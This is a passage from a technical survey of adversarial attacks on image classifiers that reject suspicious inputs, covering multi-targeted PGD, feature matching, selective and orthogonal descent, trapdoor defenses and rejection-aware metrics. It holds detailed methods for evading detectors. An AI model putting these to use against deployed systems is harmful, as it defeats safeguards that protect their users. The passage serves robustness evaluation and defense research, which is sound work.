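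Tramèr and colleagues describe the second line as raising the scores of all the wrong-class detectors, which wastes part of the perturbation budget. The formula they print takes a maximum, so each step raises only the highest of those scores. This also wastes budget, and it can waste more, because the attack may use its remaining budget on a single detector that the system never checks.

### A higher loss with the same prediction

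For the generative classifier, the original attack maximizes

L(x′, y) = max_{i≠y} h_i(x′)

This loss leaves out the true class's score, so a perturbation that raises every detector's score by the same amount improves the loss but leaves the prediction correct. In the next table, the true class is cat and τ is 4. Each score in the second row is 4 higher than in the first.

| Image | Scores for cat, dog, fox | Original loss | Dog's lead over the best other class | Result |
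|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5, 2, 1 | 2 | −3 | accepted as cat |
| All scores raised by 4 | 9, 6, 5 | 6 | −3 | accepted as cat |
| Successful attack | 3, 4.5, 1 | 4.5 | 1.5 | accepted as dog |

The original loss ranks the second image above the third, although only the third is an attack. More steps or a larger budget would not fix this, because the loss can keep rising while cat still scores higher than dog. Dog's lead ranks the images correctly because it doesn't change when all the scores rise by the same amount, and it turns positive only when the classifier predicts dog.

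### One run for each wrong class

A natural repair for the integrated attack is to replace its second line with h_{f(x′)}(x′), the score of the detector that the system will check. Tramèr and colleagues considered this but saw a remaining problem. If the prediction switches from dog to fox during the search, the attack has wasted its work on the dog detector. They instead fixed a target class t for the whole run and maximized

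L(x′, t) = L_t(x′) if L_t(x′) < κ

L(x′, t) = h_t(x′) otherwise

where L_t(x′) = z_t(x′) − max_{i≠t} z_i(x′)

The attack first makes the network predict t with a small lead κ, then raises the score of t's own detector. Without that lead, the first step aimed at the detector could undo the misclassification. A larger lead would waste budget, because the integrated classifier's acceptance test does not depend on the network's confidence. If the lead later falls below κ, the loss switches back to restore it.

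The attack on the generative classifier has the same form, with detector scores in place of logits:

L_t(x′) = h_t(x′) − max_{i≠t} h_i(x′)

Once t has the highest score, h_t(x′) is also the number that the system compares with τ, so raising it leads directly to acceptance.

The corrected loss can still fall when the attack makes progress, because its two lines use different scales. Suppose κ is 0.1 and dog trails by 0.2, so the loss is −0.2. If the next step puts dog ahead by 0.3 and the dog detector gives −3, the loss falls to −3. Ordinary PGD takes the step anyway, because it follows the gradient without comparing loss values. An optimizer that accepts only steps that raise the loss, like the one Stutz and colleagues used against confidence-calibrated training, could get stuck where the loss switches from one line to the other. For the same reason, an attacker with several candidate images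 should choose between them by checking the success condition rather than comparing their losses.

Tramèr and colleagues ran the attack with 100 PGD steps for each wrong class, which means nine runs per image on CIFAR-10, and kept the best result. This multi-targeted attack has an advantage over an untargeted one because the class that is easiest to make the network predict may have a detector that is hard to fool. An untargeted attack on a cat image might move towards dog, whose logit is closest, and then fail to raise the dog detector's score to τ within the budget. Another class might take more steps to reach but have a detector that is easier to fool. The multi-targeted attack finds that solution because one of its runs aims only at that class.

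Running the attack once per class also helps against classifiers that cannot reject inputs. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) introduced this method as MultiTargeted and reported that it often needed fewer steps than other versions of PGD. MultiTargeted reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' public CIFAR-10 network to 44.03% at a budget of 8/255, which put it first on that network's leaderboard.

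Tramèr and colleagues also attacked an ensemble whose designers had claimed 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10. An attack with the margin loss reduced accuracy to below 20%. Accuracy fell below 5% when they targeted each of the nine wrong classes, repeated each run from five random starts and kept any success found along the way.

### How much robustness was left

Tramèr and colleagues tested asymmetrical adversarial training by attacking the pre-trained CIFAR-10 detectors that Yin and colleagues had released. They used a budget of 8/255, and the table gives robust accuracy at a 5% false positive rate.

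| Decision rule | Original attack | Multi-targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated | 30% | 11% |
| Generative | 55% | 37% |

These drops don't isolate the effect of the corrected loss, because the new attack also fixes a target and takes 900 steps per image in total. Running the original losses for as many steps would show how much of each drop came from the extra computation.

The 37% is lower than both the robust accuracy of ordinary adversarial training and the 44.03% that Gowal and colleagues measured on a network that cannot reject inputs. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the attacks used in training were too weak. They saw the same pattern in ME-Net, a defense that deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image. Its adversarially trained version kept 32% accuracy under their attack, while the same kind of network reached over 40% with adversarial training alone.

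Tramèr and colleagues also pointed to a gap in the training objective. The cat detector is trained on altered images of dogs and foxes but not of cats, so an attacker may be able to lower its score on a cat image. Lowering that score alone usually leads to a rejection. If the cat score falls from 5 to 1 while the dog score stays at 2 and the fox score at 1, the prediction becomes dog, but the input is rejected because 2 is below the threshold of 4. The lower cat score still makes the attack easier, because the dog score now has to reach only 4 instead of passing 5. They suggested training all the detectors on altered versions of every image.

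Neither attack reduced the accuracy to zero, and no proof sets a lower limit on the accuracy that a better attack would leave. Tramèr and colleagues nevertheless thought that they had come close to the true figures, and gave four reasons:

- The defense is simple, with no component likely to cause gradient masking, which is when a defense makes gradients useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples.
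- The detectors are interpretable, as other robust models are.
- The attack is simple too, so it is less likely to contain errors or to waste budget on unnecessary goals.
- Doubling the steps to 200 and using ten random restarts lowered the accuracy by only one more percentage point.

The first two reasons are weak here. Both were already true when Tramèr and colleagues expected the defense to hold, but their attack then removed 19 points from one version and 18 from the other. The reasons suggest that gradients are useful, but not that a particular loss uses them well.

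Only the fourth reason is a measurement. More steps and restarts can show that the search has converged on its loss, but they can't reveal a fault in the loss, as the evaluation of Roth and colleagues' noise detector showed. The check is more convincing here because the corrected attack targets the two conditions that the system tests. A stronger attack could lower the integrated classifier's accuracy by at most 11 more points. The 37% is less certain, and Tramèr and colleagues asked readers to try to lower the accuracy further, especially for the generative classifier.

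### Matching the features of a clean image

Attacking a different defense required a less direct objective. In *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (2018), Li, Bradshaw and Sharma built a classifier that models how images of each class are generated. Some researchers had conjectured that adversarial images lie away from the real data. If so, such a model should assign them a low likelihood under every class.

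For each class, the classifier encodes the image as a range of possible latent vectors, which are short numerical descriptions. It samples ten of them and uses each to reconstruct the image and the label. The class's score has four terms: the error in the reconstructed image, the error in the reconstructed label, and two terms for how probable the latent vector is. On CIFAR-10, the classifier works on features Φ(x) from an inner layer of VGG, a standard image network, instead of pixels.

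A detector then uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how much the resulting class probabilities differ from the average probabilities for training images of the predicted class. It rejects the input if the divergence is too high.

In Li and colleagues' own experiments, standard attacks failed to reduce accuracy to 0% on MNIST even at an L∞ budget of 0.5. With pixel values between 0 and 1, that budget lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. A classifier can label that grey image correctly for at most one class, so the attacks were missing solutions that had to exist.

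Tramèr and colleagues compared the four terms and found that only the label error differed much between classes. They used PGD to raise this term for the true class, averaging over 100 latent vectors to reduce the effect of the randomness. The classifier's accuracy fell below 5% on both datasets. The attack's objective did not include the detector, but the detector caught only 20% of the altered images on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10.

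To evade the detector as well, they first tried minimizing the KL divergence directly. This did not work, and it was slow because each step needed the scores for all classes. Part of the difficulty is that the attacker has to lower the divergence while keeping the prediction at a wrong class. Low divergence alone is not success, since an unaltered image usually has it already.

Matching an inner representation deals with both conditions at once. The attacker picks a clean image x_t from another class t and, on CIFAR-10, minimizes

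‖Φ(x′) − Φ(x_t)‖²

Everything after Φ, including the detector, depends on the image only through these features. If x′ and x_t have the same features, the system treats them identically, apart from its own randomness. The attacker only needs to choose an x_t that the system accepts and classifies as t. Unlike the KL attack's objective, this one has no detector term to balance against misclassification. The attack succeeded on every image. An earlier version, which matched the logits reconstructed from the latent vectors, had succeeded 99% of the time.

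On MNIST, the classifier has no VGG features to match, and the best altered images succeeded with 90% probability each time the system classified them. The classifier's randomness may account for the remaining 10%, since it also misclassified clean images up to 10% of the time. When Tramèr and colleagues fixed the random samples, they reached 100% with a simpler attack. They again raised the label error for the true class and stopped at the first step where the image also passed the detector.

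Logit matching is hard to do on adversarially trained networks, and feature matching probably is too. The success of feature matching on an ordinary VGG network therefore doesn't mean it would work on Yin and colleagues' detectors.

### An inconsistent loss that worked

In *EMPIR*, Sen, Ravindran and Raghunathan (2020) combined networks that store their weights and activations at different numerical precisions. They argued that low-precision networks are more robust and full-precision ones more accurate on clean images, so an ensemble could be both. The CIFAR-10 version has one full-precision network and two low-precision ones, and outputs the class with the most votes. It never rejects an input, so an attack succeeds if that class is wrong.

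Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three networks' probabilities and ran PGD on the cross-entropy of the average. They knew this loss was inconsistent, because two networks are enough to decide the vote.

The loss can rank a failed attack above a successful one. Suppose there are two classes, cat and dog, and the attack alters an image of a cat. If the three networks give cat probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.01, the average is 0.37, but two networks still vote for cat, so the attack fails. If the probabilities are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.90, the average is higher, at 0.60, but two networks vote for dog, so the attack succeeds.

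Even so, 100 steps of this attack reduced the accuracy to 1.5% at a budget of 0.031. Sen and colleagues had reported 13.5% after 40 steps at the larger budget of 0.1. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that their guidelines are not strict rules. They had planned to write a better loss only if the simple one failed, and they left open whether a consistent loss would bring the accuracy to 0%.

The averaged loss is less harmful than the original loss for Yin and colleagues' generative classifier. At the averaged loss's optimum, all three networks give the true class a probability of zero, so none of them votes for it. The loss can misrank images before that point and waste budget on a third network, but an attack that gets close enough to the optimum succeeds. The generative classifier's loss offers no such guarantee, because it can rise indefinitely while the prediction stays correct.

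Consistency also doesn't determine how well a loss works in practice. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) compared losses on classifiers that cannot reject inputs, where both cross-entropy and the margin loss reach their best values only on misclassified images. The margin loss was more reliable on average but did worse than cross-entropy on some networks. Switching between the two during a single PGD run lowered robust accuracy by about one more percentage point on average.

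An inconsistent loss is most misleading when the attack fails. The images that broke EMPIR are misclassified whatever loss produced them, and anyone can confirm this by running the ensemble on them. There was no such check for the 55% that survived Yin and colleagues' attack. Each of those images might have been robust, or the attack might have reached a high loss while the prediction stayed correct.

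## Meeting two conditions at once, and dealing with the threshold (2020–2026)

The corrected attack on asymmetrical adversarial training worked on the classifier until the prediction was wrong, and then on the detector. Most attacks on detectors instead work on both at every step, by maximizing a weighted sum:

L(x′, y) − λ · g(x′)

Here L grows as the classifier gets closer to a mistake, g is the detector score, and λ weights the detector score. Any gradient method can optimize the sum, but the attacker has to find a λ that works, and sometimes no single value works for the whole search.

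### One weight for the whole search

*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun et al., 2021) explains why attacks on detectors need such a weight when PGD on an ordinary classifier does not. On an ordinary classifier, PGD only has to raise one loss, because clipping the pixels keeps the image within the budget. With a detector, the attack must also avoid detection, a condition as complicated as misclassification, and clipping can't enforce either one.

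A made-up case shows how a fixed λ can fail. Suppose the attack can move only along one line, and every step towards the wrong class also raises the detector score. Near the clean image, the network is confident, so its cross-entropy rises by only 0.1 per unit of movement, while the detector score rises by 1. Moving towards the wrong class improves the sum only if λ is below 0.1. Past the class boundary, the cross-entropy rises by 4 per unit and the detector score by 0.5. If the detector rejects the image there, the attack has to move back a little, which improves the sum only if λ is above 8, so the attacker would have to change λ during the search.

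### A defense that plants its own weakness

The weighted sum failed when the designers of one defense tried it, but later worked for an outside researcher. *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2019) proposed giving attackers an easy target, called a honeypot or trapdoor. For each class, the defender picks a faint pattern, such as five small squares of random noise at 10% strength, and trains the network to assign any image with that pattern to the class while still classifying ordinary images correctly. An attack that targets the class should find this planted shortcut before a natural weakness.

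To recognize such attacks, the defender averages the network's activations over many images that contain the pattern. This average is the trapdoor's signature. When the network assigns a new image to a class, the detector computes the cosine similarity between the image's activations and that class's signature, and rejects the image if the similarity is above a threshold.

With a trapdoor for every class, the detector caught at least 94% of the images from each of six standard attacks at a 5% false positive rate. The detection rate stayed between 97% and 100% when Shan and colleagues made Carlini and Wagner's attack more confident by raising κ, the required logit lead, from 0 to 100. They suggest that confident attacks follow the planted shortcut more closely. At most 3% of the images made by attacking a copy of the network without trapdoors fooled the protected network.

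Shan and colleagues also proved that an image whose activations closely resemble a trapdoor's will very probably be assigned to the trapdoor's class. But the defense depends on the converse, that images assigned to the class resemble the trapdoor. They acknowledge that they did not prove this, and they relied on the six attacks as evidence.

### Carlini's partial break

After a conference had accepted the paper, Nicholas Carlini offered to test the defense. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (Carlini, 2020) describes an attack that took him two and a half hours from his first look at the code. He began with the weighted sum, using cross-entropy for L and the similarity to the signature for g. This attack lowered the detector's AUC to 0.46 with an L∞ budget of 8/255 and 100 steps.

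AUC is the area under the curve that plots a detector's detection rate against its false positive rate as the threshold varies. It is the probability that a random attacked image gets a higher score than a random clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. With an AUC of 0.46, the detector rated attacked images as slightly less suspicious than clean ones. The defense's designers had claimed an AUC of at least 0.97 against existing attacks, and 0.76 against the strongest adaptive attack they tried, which had a budget 6.3 times as large.

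Shan and colleagues had already tried a weighted sum of the same form without success, and Carlini could not explain why his worked. The choice of λ is one possible explanation. Tuning it by hand, he found that 5 was too small, 10 was too large and 8 worked, so a sweep over 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 would have missed the useful range.

Carlini then replaced the sum with an attack that alternates between the two goals, and the AUC fell to 0.02. The detector caught none of the attacked images at a 10% false positive rate. This detection rate is more direct evidence than the AUC, which also averages over thresholds that nobody would use. If 30% of attacked images scored above every clean image and the other 70% scored below every clean image, the AUC would be only 0.30, but the detector could catch 30% of attacks with no false positives.

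An attacker also doesn't need to know the signature. Ordinary attacks on the network produce images whose activations resemble it, so averaging the activations of many such images gives an estimate. Carlini argues more generally that if an attacker can find two adversarial versions of an image whose activations are at right angles, and submits one of them at random, the detector can catch at most half of these attacks. For a single signature, this holds only if the threshold is above about 0.71, because a signature halfway between the two activations has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with each.

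Shan and colleagues added both attacks to the final version of their paper and agreed that the attacks break the basic defense. They also tested a revision in which the detector compares only a random sample of the activations, and the defender can change the sample at any time. On MNIST, the attack with a known signature succeeded almost 90% of the time when the detector compared all the activations and 40% when it compared a random 5% of them. Planting several trapdoors per class made little difference to that attack. Shan and colleagues described these results as preliminary, and Carlini did not test the revised defense in his paper.

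### Selective descent

Bryniarski and colleagues, including Carlini, turned the alternating attack into a general method. They say an attack wastes perturbation when it goes well past one condition without meeting the other. For example, it may produce an image that the network misclassifies with great confidence but the detector rejects, or one that the detector accepts by a wide margin but the network still classifies correctly.

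Their first remedy, selective descent, uses one gradient at a time. For a target class t, each step follows this rule:

- if the network does not predict t, move to make t more likely;
- if the network predicts t, move to lower the detector score.

This is the same kind of switch that Tramèr and colleagues used against asymmetrical adversarial training, but without their small logit lead. The attack never adds the two gradients, so it needs no λ and isn't affected if one gradient is 1,000 times as large as the other.

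The next table shows a made-up search against a detector that accepts inputs with scores up to 0.5. The margin is the target class's logit minus the highest other logit.

| Step | Margin | Detector score | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.0 | 0.10 | classifier |
| 1 | −0.8 | 0.50 | classifier |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.80 | detector |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.60 | detector |
| 4 | −0.1 | 0.40 | classifier |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.45 | success |

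At step 4 the attack has lowered the score enough, but the image is no longer misclassified. The next step restores the misclassification. Because the search can cross the class boundary many times, the final image may be classified correctly. The attacker should therefore check the success condition after every step and save any image that meets it.

### Orthogonal descent

Selective descent can be slow when the two goals conflict, because each step on the classifier may undo the last step on the detector. Orthogonal descent changes the direction of each step so that a step on one has little effect on the other.

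Write a for the direction that raises the classifier loss L fastest, and b for the direction that lowers the detector score fastest. For a step on the classifier, the attacker removes from a its component along b:

a′ = a − (a · b / ‖b‖²) · b

Take a = (2, 1) and b = (−1, 1), as if the image had two pixels. Then a · b = −1 and ‖b‖² = 2, so

a′ = (2, 1) + ½ · (−1, 1) = (1.5, 1.5)

Because a′ · b is zero, a small step along a′ leaves the detector score unchanged to a first approximation. The step also keeps most of the progress on the classifier, since a′ · a is 4.5, compared with 5 for the original direction. For a step on the detector, the attacker swaps the roles of a and b and gets (−0.6, 1.2), which is perpendicular to a.

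Neither paper prints this formula correctly. Under the usual notation, Bryniarski and colleagues' equation subtracts the component of b along a, which gives (2.4, 1.2), only a longer step in the original direction. They explain that the result is orthogonal to the detector's gradient, so they evidently meant the formula above. Carlini's equation divides by the product of the two gradients' lengths instead of by ‖b‖², which gives about (1.68, 1.32). A step in that direction still raises the detector score slightly. His equation is exact only when the two gradients have the same length.

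Even the correct projection removes the component that a and b share when it would help with both goals. If b were (1, 1), the original direction a would help with both, but the projection would give (0.5, −0.5) and reduce the progress on the classifier from 5 to 0.5. An attacker could avoid this by projecting only when a · b is negative. Clipping to the budget can also leave the step no longer perpendicular to b, since it may cancel the change to some pixels and not others.

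### Success at a fixed false positive rate

Bryniarski and colleagues report results as SR@N, the share of targeted attacks that succeed when the defender sets the detection threshold to give an N% false positive rate. An SR@5 of 94% could mean that 94% of the images are classified as the target class and the detector catches none of them, or that all of them are classified as the target class and the detector catches 6%.

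The attack's success rate falls as N rises because the detector becomes stricter. Bryniarski and colleagues use 5%, a common choice for earlier detectors, and 50%, which they regard as an extreme limit because the defense rejects half of all clean inputs.

The two figures are comparable only if the attack was not built for one particular threshold. Suppose a detector's threshold is 0.5 at a 5% false positive rate and 0.2 at 50%, and it accepts images that score below the threshold. An attacker works on three images, stopping on each once its score falls below 0.5, and ends with scores of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.6. Two of the three attacks succeed at the 0.5 threshold and none at 0.2. If the attacker had kept lowering the scores, they might have reached 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Two attacks would still succeed at 0.5, but one of them would also succeed at 0.2.

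An attacker who doesn't know the threshold should therefore use the whole budget to find the lowest detector score at which the image is still misclassified. Selective and orthogonal descent both do this, since they don't use the threshold and keep lowering the score while the prediction is wrong. An evaluator can also use the images from one such search to measure the attack's success at every threshold. A hinge that stops at a fixed score, like the one in the kernel density attack, is useful when the attacker knows the threshold and wants to distort the image as little as possible.

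### Four detectors under the new attacks

Bryniarski and colleagues tested both methods on four published detectors. One was the honeypot defense, including the random sampling of activations. The others were:

- Dense Layer Analysis (DLA), which trains a second network on the classifier's inner activations;
- the Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector (SID), which compares the classifier's output with that of a second classifier that first applies a wavelet transform to the image;
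- SPAM, a method from steganalysis, the search for hidden messages in images, which looks at how the differences between neighbouring pixels follow one another.

They attacked SPAM on ImageNet and the other three on CIFAR-10. Each attack targeted a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing any error. The table gives success rates at two L∞ budgets and two false positive rates (FPR).

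| Defense | Budget | Original evaluation, 5% FPR | Selective, 5% FPR | Orthogonal, 5% FPR | Selective, 50% FPR | Orthogonal, 50% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 0.01 | 2% | 99.8% | 100% | 50.5% | 93% |
| Honeypot | 0.031 | – | 99.6% | 100% | 62.8% | 92% |
| DLA | 0.01 | at most 13% | 83% | 37.4% | 44.1% | 16.3% |
| DLA | 0.031 | – | 100% | 100% | 86.5% | 71.8% |
| SID | 0.01 | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% | 49.1% | 76.6% |
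| SID | 0.031 | – | 100% | 100% | 88.6% | 98.4% |
| SPAM | 0.01 | 3% | – | 98.8% | – | 54% |
| SPAM | 0.031 | 3% | – | 100% | – | 62% |

At the larger budget and a 5% false positive rate, at least one method succeeded on every image for all four defenses. This was true for the honeypot even at the smaller budget, so sampling the activations at random didn't protect it on CIFAR-10. The 2% figure in the original evaluation excludes the attacks Carlini developed, which had already done far better on MNIST.

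Orthogonal descent did much better than selective descent on the honeypot at the strict threshold, but selective descent did better on DLA. On DLA with a budget of 0.01, an evaluation that used only orthogonal descent would have missed more than half of the attacks that selective descent found.

The honeypot and DLA designers confirmed that the altered images evaded their original systems. The SPAM result is less direct because Bryniarski and colleagues replaced the original ensemble of classifiers with a small neural network. They also used a smooth approximation of SPAM's counts of rounded pixel differences, since the counts themselves give no useful gradient. The result shows that attackers can disguise these pixel statistics, but the published ensemble might have behaved somewhat differently.

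### A layer-based detector from 2025

More recent detectors come with adaptive tests of this kind. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) is based on the observation that an adversarial change often grows sharply at a few layers of a network, while harmless changes such as cropping grow more evenly. Its detector combines two scores. The first comes from small networks that reconstruct the activations of earlier layers from those of the last layer, and it rises when the errors are large and concentrated in a few layers. The second compares the change in the output with the change in the activations when slight, learned transformations are applied to the image.

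To combine the scores, the defender measures where each one falls among clean images and converts that position to a standard normal value r or l. The detector score is

r² + l²

Because of the squares, an unusually low score is as suspicious as an unusually high one. An r of −2 adds 4, the same as an r of 2. An attacker therefore has to bring both scores close to the middle of the clean range instead of pushing them as low as possible.

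Yun and colleagues attacked this combined score directly by maximizing cross-entropy minus λ times the score, with λ set to 0.25, 0.5 and 1. They used 50 PGD steps and BPDA, the substitute-gradient method, to get past the conversion to normal values. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Robust accuracy here is the share of inputs for which the attack failed to produce an accepted wrong answer.

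| Attack | 5% FPR | 50% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, oblivious to the detector | 99.3% | 99.95% |
| Orthogonal descent | 33.7% | 80.8% |
| Weighted sum, λ = 0.25 | 23.4% | 74.8% |
| Weighted sum, λ = 0.5 | 22.6% | 73.0% |
| Weighted sum, λ = 1 | 20.7% | 68.5% |

At a 5% false positive rate, the adaptive attacks reduced robust accuracy from 99.3% to about 21%, and Yun and colleagues acknowledge that the attacks put the detector under heavy strain. The true figure is probably lower. The attack was strongest at λ = 1, the largest weight tested, so the best weight may be higher. Results at the 5% rate varied too much between runs to rank the weights (the standard deviation at λ = 1 was 8 points), but the trend is clearer at a 50% rate. A sweep should continue until the attack gets weaker on both sides of the best weight. The figures are also averages over five runs, whereas an attacker would keep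 the best result for each image across all runs and weights, which could only lower robust accuracy.

The weighted sum did better here than the method designed to replace it. Yun and colleagues measured the two gradients on images that had already fooled the classifier. The direction for causing a mistake and the direction for lowering the reconstruction score usually opposed each other, with a median cosine similarity of −0.76. At that angle, removing the conflicting component leaves only about 42% of a step's progress on the classifier. This may explain part of the difference, although they did not test this explanation.

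The robust accuracy at a 50% false positive rate ignores the clean images that the defense rejects, unlike the robust error with rejection. At that threshold, the system answered only 48.7% of clean images correctly, so its robust accuracy of 68.5% doesn't mean that it would give useful answers on 68.5% of inputs.

Yun and colleagues compare their detector with the four older ones under orthogonal descent. Their figures for the older detectors match those of Bryniarski and colleagues. They list a robust accuracy of 62.6% for DLA at a budget of 0.01, but selective descent leaves only 17%. They also include BEYOND, a 2024 detector that uses a large self-supervised network to check whether an image agrees with altered copies of itself. At 8/255 and a 5% false positive rate, BEYOND had a robust accuracy of 13.8% under orthogonal descent, compared with 33.7% for the new detector. At 0.01, BEYOND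 did better, at 88.4% compared with 75.4%.

To check for gradient masking, Yun and colleagues ran SimBA, an attack that needs no gradients and queries the network up to 1,000 times for each image. The system kept 97.6% robust accuracy. But SimBA ignored the detector score, so it was another oblivious attack and could reveal masked gradients only in the classifier.

### Adversarial training on either side

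The same detector seemed much stronger in front of an adversarially trained classifier. Against the weighted-sum attack, robust accuracy was between 93.3% and 93.6% at a 5% false positive rate. In a separate test with three adversarially trained classifiers, robust accuracy was between 74.6% and 83.1%. The classifier that reached 83.1% had 55.9% robust accuracy without the detector.

These gains are plausible, because an attacker who needs most of the budget to cause a mistake has little left to evade the detector. But the evidence comes from short untargeted attacks, and multi-targeted attacks lowered the accuracy of other defenses that combined rejection with adversarial training. As before, the sweep stopped at λ = 1, and that weight gave the strongest attack.

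A defender can instead apply adversarial training to the detector. In *Sample Efficient Detection and Classification of Adversarial Attacks via Self-Supervised Embeddings*, Moayeri and Feizi (2021) trained a linear detector on the output of a fixed, pre-trained network. On ImageNet, adversarial training raised the detector's robustness to an adaptive L2 attack by 32%, to 71.7%. A stronger attack might reduce that figure, as with the detector that Metzen and colleagues retrained in 2017.

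### Keeping the false positive rate where it should be

An SR@N figure describes a deployed system only if the false positive rate there is really N%. The defender estimates the threshold from a sample of clean inputs, as with the confidence thresholds described earlier. Yun and colleagues give a rule for this that accounts for the size of the sample. With n clean scores in increasing order and a desired rate α, the threshold is the score at position

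k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

For n = 100 and α = 0.05, k is 96. A new clean input is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined order, and the defense rejects it only if it takes one of the top five. The expected false positive rate is therefore at most 5/101, or about 4.95%.

The guarantee holds on average over possible samples, but a single small sample can give a rate far from the guaranteed one. Across repeated samples of 100 images, the rate on new images had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. With samples of 2,500 images, the standard deviation fell to 0.25 points.

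The rule also depends on future clean inputs resembling the sample. With a threshold meant to give a 5% false positive rate, the detector rejected 35% of images with added Gaussian noise and 78.8% of pixelated ones. Setting a new threshold on images of the same kind brought both rates back to about 5%. The new threshold has to be looser, which makes the detector easier to evade on those images, but Yun and colleagues report only false positive rates at the new threshold.

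### Why automated attacks struggle with rejection

Tools such as AutoAttack run a fixed set of attacks so that researchers don't have to design an attack for each defense. In 2021, Bryniarski and colleagues wrote that these tools were hard to apply to detectors. For example, the R(x) defense had misleadingly high accuracy under AutoAttack.

An attacker could adapt such a tool by giving it the merged classifier G and changing the tool's untargeted losses so that they don't reward rejection. The detector would also need usable gradients, and SPAM shows that someone may have to write a smooth substitute by hand.

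Bryniarski and colleagues suggested adding orthogonal steps to automated tools, but they warned against applying their attack blindly, since other defenses may need other ways of avoiding waste. The later results support the warning, since orthogonal descent worked best against the honeypot, selective descent against DLA, and a plain weighted sum against the detector of Yun and colleagues. A tool could run all three with several weights and target classes and keep any image that the full system accepts and misclassifies.

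## Whether a rejection counts as a success for the defense (2019–2023)

An attacker who needs the system to accept and misclassify an image gains nothing from a rejection. Researchers disagree about whether an evaluation should assume such an attacker. Suppose an attack alters 100 images, and the defended system classifies 60 correctly, rejects 25, and accepts but misclassifies 15. If every rejection counts as an error, the error rate is 40%. If rejecting an altered image does not count as an error, the rate is 15%. If each rejection counts as 0.3 of an error, the rate is 15 + 0.3 × 25, or 22.5%.

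All three figures come from one attack. A worst-case evaluation needs a separate search for each measure, because an attacker who benefits from rejections would also try to make the system reject the other 60 images.

### Full-cost, free and fixed-cost rejections

Write S(x) for the output of the whole system, which is either a class or ⊥. The strictest measure is ordinary robust error, the average over inputs of

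max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of 1{S(x′) ≠ y}

Here 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A rejection is not equal to y, so it counts as a full error. This measure suits systems that cannot safely go without an answer. Chen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that rejects an altered speed-limit sign and then needs a person to adjust the speed. But under this measure the option to reject is useless, because replacing every rejection with a guess can never increase the error.

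Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, argue that rejecting altered inputs should be free. A medical model that suspects an attack can ask for further tests, and a car can avoid an object or stop, without either knowing the right answer. To rule out a system that rejects everything, they separate two kinds of error. Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the system rejects or misclassifies. Adversarial error is the share of inputs for which the system accepts and misclassifies some allowed perturbation. They minimize

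natural error + λ · adversarial error

Which system is better can depend on the weight λ. Suppose system A has a natural error of 10% and an adversarial error of 15%, while system B has 20% and 8%. A has the lower weighted total at λ = 1 (25 against 28), but B has the lower total at λ = 3 (44 against 55).

Tramèr's robust error with rejection uses the same two conditions but counts each input at most once. It therefore lies between the larger of the two errors and their sum, so for system A it is between 15% and 25%. This measure needs no λ, but it gives the rejection of a clean image the same weight as a wrong answer.

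*ATRO* instead sets a fixed cost c for any rejection, whether or not someone has altered the input. The loss on one input is

max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of [ 1{S(x′) is a wrong class} + c · 1{S(x′) = ⊥} ]

The loss is 1 if the attacker can cause an accepted mistake, c if the attacker can cause only a rejection, and 0 otherwise. The value of c must lie between 0 and 1/2. If c were 0, a system could reject every input and incur no loss. With two classes, a guess at the more likely class is wrong at most half the time, so rejecting cannot lower the expected loss when c is 1/2 or more. With K classes, the same argument gives a limit of 1 − 1/K.

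A system that rejects every input has an average loss of c, which serves as a baseline. In the opening example, the defense's loss is 0.15 + 0.25c, which is lower than c only if c is above 0.2. The defense therefore does better than the baseline when c is 0.3, with a loss of 0.225, but worse when c is 0.1, with a loss of 0.175.

### The price on clean inputs

Avoiding accepted mistakes usually means rejecting more clean inputs. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, prove this for two classes by fixing the boundary between them and enlarging the region where the system rejects. Clean inputs that the system used to classify correctly in the added region become errors. Altered inputs that it used to misclassify there stop being errors. One error rate therefore rises and the other falls, provided that both kinds of input occur in the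 region. (Their printed proof swaps the two halves of the region when it computes the adversarial error, but the conclusion still holds.)

Al Makdah and colleagues conclude that abstaining can improve robustness only by worsening performance on clean inputs. Their proof supports this only for a fixed class boundary. A designer who also changes the classifier may be able to improve both robustness and performance on clean inputs.

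Laidlaw and Feizi compared these two approaches. Their baseline takes a trained classifier that cannot reject and rejects any input within a distance γ of a class boundary. Suppose this system accepts and misclassifies an altered image x′ within the budget ε of the clean image x. Every point within γ of x′ must then have the same wrong class, including the point reached by moving a distance γ from x′ towards x, which is at most ε − γ from x. The system can therefore accept a mistake only on inputs where the original classifier already fails within ε − γ. However, it also rejects every clean image within γ of a boundary.

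Their own method, Combined Abstention Robustness Learning (CARL), trains one network with an extra class for abstaining. With p_a as the probability of that class, one version of the training loss on altered images is

−log( p_y + p_a )

This loss is small if the network gives high probability to either the correct class or abstaining. An attack that maximizes it must lower both probabilities, so at its optimum the system accepts the image and misclassifies it. Laidlaw and Feizi tested both methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with six variants of PGD and DeepFool. CARL had lower natural and adversarial errors than the baseline.

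### An attack that only an abstaining system can resist

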